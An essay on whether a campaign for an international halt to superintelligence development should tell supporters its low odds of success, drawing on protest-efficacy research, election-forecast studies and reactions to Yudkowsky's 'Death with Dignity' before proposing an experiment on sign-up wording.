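A casual news reader relies on a campaigner for very little. He may be deciding whether to worry about AI, or at most whether to sign a petition. He can see that governments haven't agreed to a halt, and he expects campaigners to sound keen on their own ideas. A campaigner with space for only two sentences can reasonably use them to describe the danger and what she wants governments to do.

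She still has to be careful, because a journalist may cut everything but one line. "A treaty will save us" is a bad line to be remembered for if she doesn't believe it. She could instead say, "Governments could stop the race to superintelligence, and they should, but neither Washington nor Beijing is willing to yet." Then he knows where things stand without having to interpret a percentage.

Someone who reads about the campaign in a newspaper may donate next month and apply for a job next year without having seen the odds of success. The campaign can leave the odds off the front page of its website, but it should state them on the donation page and in every job advertisement.

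## What admitting low odds does to support

A campaign that writes "we'll probably fail" on its donation page will probably lose some donors. Losing a few would do little harm, but losing most of them may soon end the campaign. There doesn't seem to be a published experiment on how people react to the odds of an AI treaty, so the evidence has to come from protests, elections and the comments under one blog post.

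### Believing that the group can succeed

Psychologists use "efficacy" for the belief that a group can solve its problem by acting together. *Toward an Integrative Social Identity Model of Collective Action* (Van Zomeren, Postmes and Spears, 2008) combined data on this belief and support for protest from 53 samples, totaling 12,758 people. The average correlation was 0.34, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A sense of injustice (0.35) and identification with the group (0.38) predicted protest about as well as efficacy did.

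Efficacy predicts people's intentions better than their behaviour, with correlations of 0.36 and 0.25 respectively. An update by Agostini and van Zomeren (2021), *Toward a comprehensive and potentially cross-cultural model of why people engage in collective action*, covered 403 samples and found a similar gap. Its online supplement, *Coding Western vs. non-Western*, gives 0.40 for intentions and attitudes but 0.24 for behaviour. The 0.24 figure is the better guide for a campaign, which needs people to act.

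Suppose 10% of visitors to a campaign's website would sign up if it didn't mention the odds. Suppose also that reading the odds lowers their belief in the campaign by half a standard deviation, enough to move an average visitor down to about the 31st percentile. If the whole 0.24 correlation between belief and willingness to act is causal, their willingness to act falls by 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.12 standard deviations, and sign-ups fall from 10% to about 8%. The campaign loses about a fifth of its recruits, which hurts it but doesn't ruin it.

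The half a standard deviation is a guess, and some of the correlation may exist because taking part in a protest makes people more confident. Only seven of the efficacy samples in the 2021 update allow a causal conclusion. Their average correlation was 0.40, close to the 0.37 in the rest, so confidence probably does make people somewhat more likely to take part.

In one typical question, researchers asked whether people agreed that "together we can change" the problem, which is close to asking whether change is feasible. In another, they asked how much a protest would increase the chances of the government changing its plans, which is a question about the protest's marginal effect. Someone who gives a treaty a 3% chance could answer yes to the first and "quite a lot" to the second. A campaign can therefore admit low odds without denying either of the beliefs that go with taking part, although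 some readers will take "3%" to mean "it can't be done".

People also protest for reasons that have little to do with winning. In the 2021 update, moral conviction correlated with behaviour at 0.35, compared with 0.24 for efficacy. The 0.35 comes from only ten samples, so the difference could be chance. But someone who writes to her senator because she thinks it would be wrong to keep quiet has less reason to stop when she hears that the odds are low.

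Protesters in dictatorships often have little reason to expect the government to give in. *Resistance in Repressive Contexts* (2021) therefore looks at other kinds of efficacy, including the beliefs that one's own participation matters and that protest strengthens the movement. A treaty campaigner could honestly encourage both beliefs. The first person to write to a congressional office about superintelligence can make a difference there, however unlikely a treaty is.

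### Low expectations and radical action

Low expectations might also change the kind of action people take. In *Explaining Radical Group Behaviour*, Tausch, Becker and colleagues (2011) suspected that people turn to more extreme methods when they feel powerless. They surveyed 332 German students about tuition fees, 156 Indian Muslims about their community's disadvantages and 466 British Muslims about British foreign policy.

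The students rated how likely they were to join various protests, from 1 to 7. Each extra point of belief that students could win went with a rise of 0.36 points for conventional protest, such as demonstrations and leaflets, and a fall of 0.02 points for violence, such as arson and attacks on police. The researchers had predicted a fall for violence, but this one was tiny, and so few students would consider violence that the answers were hard to analyse. Students who believed in their group were, if anything, slightly more willing to block roads and buildings.

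These surveys can't show that feeling powerless makes anyone violent. Even so, Becker and Tausch concluded in a later review that people support radical action most when they think their group has little power. Other researchers found the reverse in at least one case, where the people who justified radical action after a court ruling had more faith in their group.

A treaty campaign should still take the possibility of violence seriously, because even one violent supporter could do great harm. The dangerous message would be that nothing lawful can work. Tausch and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people chose to break the rules when their way into a better-off group was completely closed. A campaigner who thinks the treaty has a 3% chance shouldn't call it hopeless, since lawful action could still succeed, and she should give people something lawful to do. She should also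 be careful how she talks about AI developers, because among the German students, contempt for people who supported the fees predicted willingness to use violence, while anger about the fees didn't.

### What election forecasts do to turnout

Protest researchers rarely give people an actual probability, but election forecasters do it all the time. Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020), in *Projecting Confidence*, studied whether these forecasts keep voters at home. They started from a standard model in which a person votes if

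P × B + D > C

where P is the chance that her vote decides the election, B is the benefit to her if her side wins, D is her sense of duty and C is the cost of voting. A forecast that one side will almost certainly win lowers P.

In the first experiment, with 4,151 Americans, some people saw a candidate's chance of winning and others saw the expected share of the vote. Those who saw the chance of winning were more certain that the leader would win, and about one in ten mistook it for a share of the vote. In the second experiment, a game that simulated elections, people voted less as the forecast moved away from 50:50. This happened with both very high and very low forecasts, according to Pew Research Center's *Use of election forecasts in campaign coverage can confuse voters*.

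In real elections, the size of the effect varies a lot. Americans who expected one presidential candidate to "win by quite a bit" were about 2.5% less likely to vote. In French overseas territories that voted after exit polls came out, turnout was 12 percentage points lower, but an exit poll is much more conclusive than a forecast. Telling people by phone that a race was close raised turnout, but telling them by postcard, which is probably more like a sentence on a web page, had no detectable effect.

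Many Democrats blamed forecasts for Hillary Clinton's defeat in 2016, since several had put her chance of winning above 90%. In *Response to FiveThirtyEight's Podcast about our paper*, the researchers accepted that they couldn't say whether forecasts had decided the result. Someone replying under the blog post *About those claims that the election forecasts hurt the Democrats in November* (2021) doubts that polls affect voters much in a general election between two parties, but thinks they can matter more in a primary, where many candidates are similar.

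Donors who worry about AI are more like voters in a primary than in a general election, because they have other options they agree with. A donor who thinks a treaty will fail can easily give to alignment research instead. Honesty about the odds would then cost the treaty campaign money without doing much harm to AI safety.

The logic of voting only partly applies to a treaty. If forecasters' uncertainty about an election follows a bell curve, a vote for a candidate with a 2% chance of winning is about an eighth as likely to decide the result as a vote in an even race. Low odds can make a campaigner's work less valuable in the same way, because a treaty far from passing probably needs much more than one extra letter. But millions of people vote and far fewer work on a treaty, so each campaigner may still have a much larger effect than a voter.

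Very high odds also discourage voters, so a campaign that exaggerates its chances could lose helpers. Some psychologists who study protest have argued that people who are too confident of success expect change to happen whether or not they take part.

### How readers took "Death with Dignity"

Thousands of people who already cared about AI risk have heard that the odds are terrible. Yudkowsky's "Death with Dignity", published in April 2022, drew hundreds of comments, and the reactions varied widely.

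One of the best-known replies rejected the post outright. Its writer said that, whatever the odds, trying to help humanity die with dignity felt "tantamount to giving up", and that he wouldn't fight nearly as hard for that goal. Another reader said the post brought them to tears and asked for advice on coping. A third strongly disliked it and said that seeing its popularity "makes me feel like I'm going crazy".

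Others became more determined. One reader said that the post, together with a technical report on alignment, "has finally convinced me to try to solve alignment", because it showed that nobody had a plan and the experts couldn't be relied on to save everyone. Another said a similar experience had led them to reorganise their life.

A few readers reacted as Tausch and colleagues might have feared. One asked about risky last-ditch plans, adding that "a cornered rat should always fight". Another imagined that a third world war might be great, because the two sides would bomb each other's data centres and chip factories. Yudkowsky and several readers argued against desperate or unethical plans, and nothing in the discussion suggests that anyone carried one out.

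Counting these comments is not a reliable way to judge whether the post motivated more people than it discouraged. People who gave up and closed the page left no comment. The commenters were mostly regular readers of a forum about AI risk, and they were describing how they felt that day, which is an even weaker guide to behaviour than the intentions in the protest studies. We also don't know what they would have done if they hadn't read the post. The reader who decided to work on alignment had also read a discouraging technical report, and either one might have been enough to prompt that decision.

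The comments are also about more than the odds. The man who refused to "die with dignity" objected to both the goal and the phrase, and another reader thought the post would have worked better if Yudkowsky had replaced "dignity" with "heroism" throughout. A campaigner who writes "we think there's a 3% chance, and we're going to try" is giving much better odds than the post did, in a very different tone.

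### Hope among climate activists

Climate activists have had longer to work out how to keep going when they expect to lose. An activist from the protest group Scientist Rebellion wrote in the discussion of Yudkowsky's post that burnout had become a main threat to the movement. Its members responded by asking which tasks each person found rewarding and could keep doing for ten years. They found that optimism was "neither necessary nor even beneficial" for the kind of hope that drives action.

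This is encouraging, but it comes from someone who stayed. Some of the group's members were going to jail for their protests, so they were much more committed than someone reading a donation page. Academic work on climate activism suggests that fear and grief aren't enough to make people act, and that a sense of collective power helps them cope. There is also evidence that belief in a group's power predicts action only when people are hopeful. If so, a campaigner who states the odds needs to leave room for hope. She can do this honestly, because people can hope for things they don't expect.

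### When supporters find out later

Leaving out the odds also does harm if supporters discover them later, but there is very little evidence of how much. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post said his brother had dismissed AI risk partly because Yudkowsky had kept the details of some of his experiments private, which made the whole community look like a cult. Another thought that people outside the community don't much value radical honesty.

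We can at least work out how many members would have to quit to cancel the recruiting advantage of leaving out the odds. Suppose that, as in the earlier example, 100 people would join a campaign that left out the odds and 80 would join one that stated them. Leaving them out produces more lasting members only if fewer than 20 of the 100 quit when they find out. If half of the 100 find out, fewer than 40% of that half can quit.

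The 20 people whom low odds would have put off are also the ones most likely to quit when they learn the odds. If they do, staying quiet will have gained the campaign 20 members only for a while, and some may leave angry and warn their friends. That might not matter to a campaign that needs a crowd for one afternoon, but it should matter to one that hopes to work for ten years.

### Three ways to word an appeal

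Here are three versions of the same appeal, with an invented 3% chance.

| Version | Wording | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| No odds | "Governments should stop the race to superintelligence. Help us persuade them." | The most sign-ups at first, but some people leave when they learn the odds |
| Low odds alone | "Governments should stop the race to superintelligence. We think there's a 3% chance that they will." | The fewest sign-ups, because some readers take 3% to mean never |
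| Low odds and what would raise them | "We think there's a 3% chance. It would be higher if more senators said they'd support a halt that China joined. Yours hasn't said. Here's how to ask." | More sign-ups than low odds alone, and fewer unpleasant surprises than no odds |

The evidence fairly clearly favours explaining what would raise the odds rather than just stating them. Readers then learn that their own effort could matter, which is close to what the protest studies measured, and they have something lawful to do. The explanation may also prevent some confusion. If one in ten people mistake a chance of winning for a share of the vote, some will probably think "3%" means that 3% of politicians support a treaty.

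It's much less clear whether explaining the odds would attract as many people as leaving them out. The protest studies suggest it would attract slightly fewer, and nobody has measured how many of those who joined would stay. A campaign that cares only about this week's sign-ups therefore has some reason to leave the odds out. But it must tell donors and recruits the odds, because they need to know them before they commit. For them, the useful comparison is between the two versions that include the odds.

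The explanation has to be true, though. If a campaigner thinks, as in the earlier worked example, that a treaty has a 1% chance without an AI disaster and a 15% chance after one, she can't honestly tell people that letters to senators would do most to raise the odds. She could instead write, "This probably won't happen unless something goes badly wrong first, and we want senators to have a plan ready if it does." That may attract fewer people, but they will know what they are joining.

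Campaigns could settle much of this by randomly showing each visitor one of three versions of a sign-up page. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the response rate from 10% to 8%, they would need about 3,200 visitors for each version, or 9,600 in total. They should count people who turn up or write to a politician, rather than people who say they might, and count again after six months. They should also tell anyone who saw the version without the odds what the odds are before that person gives money or leaves a job, and record how many change their minds.
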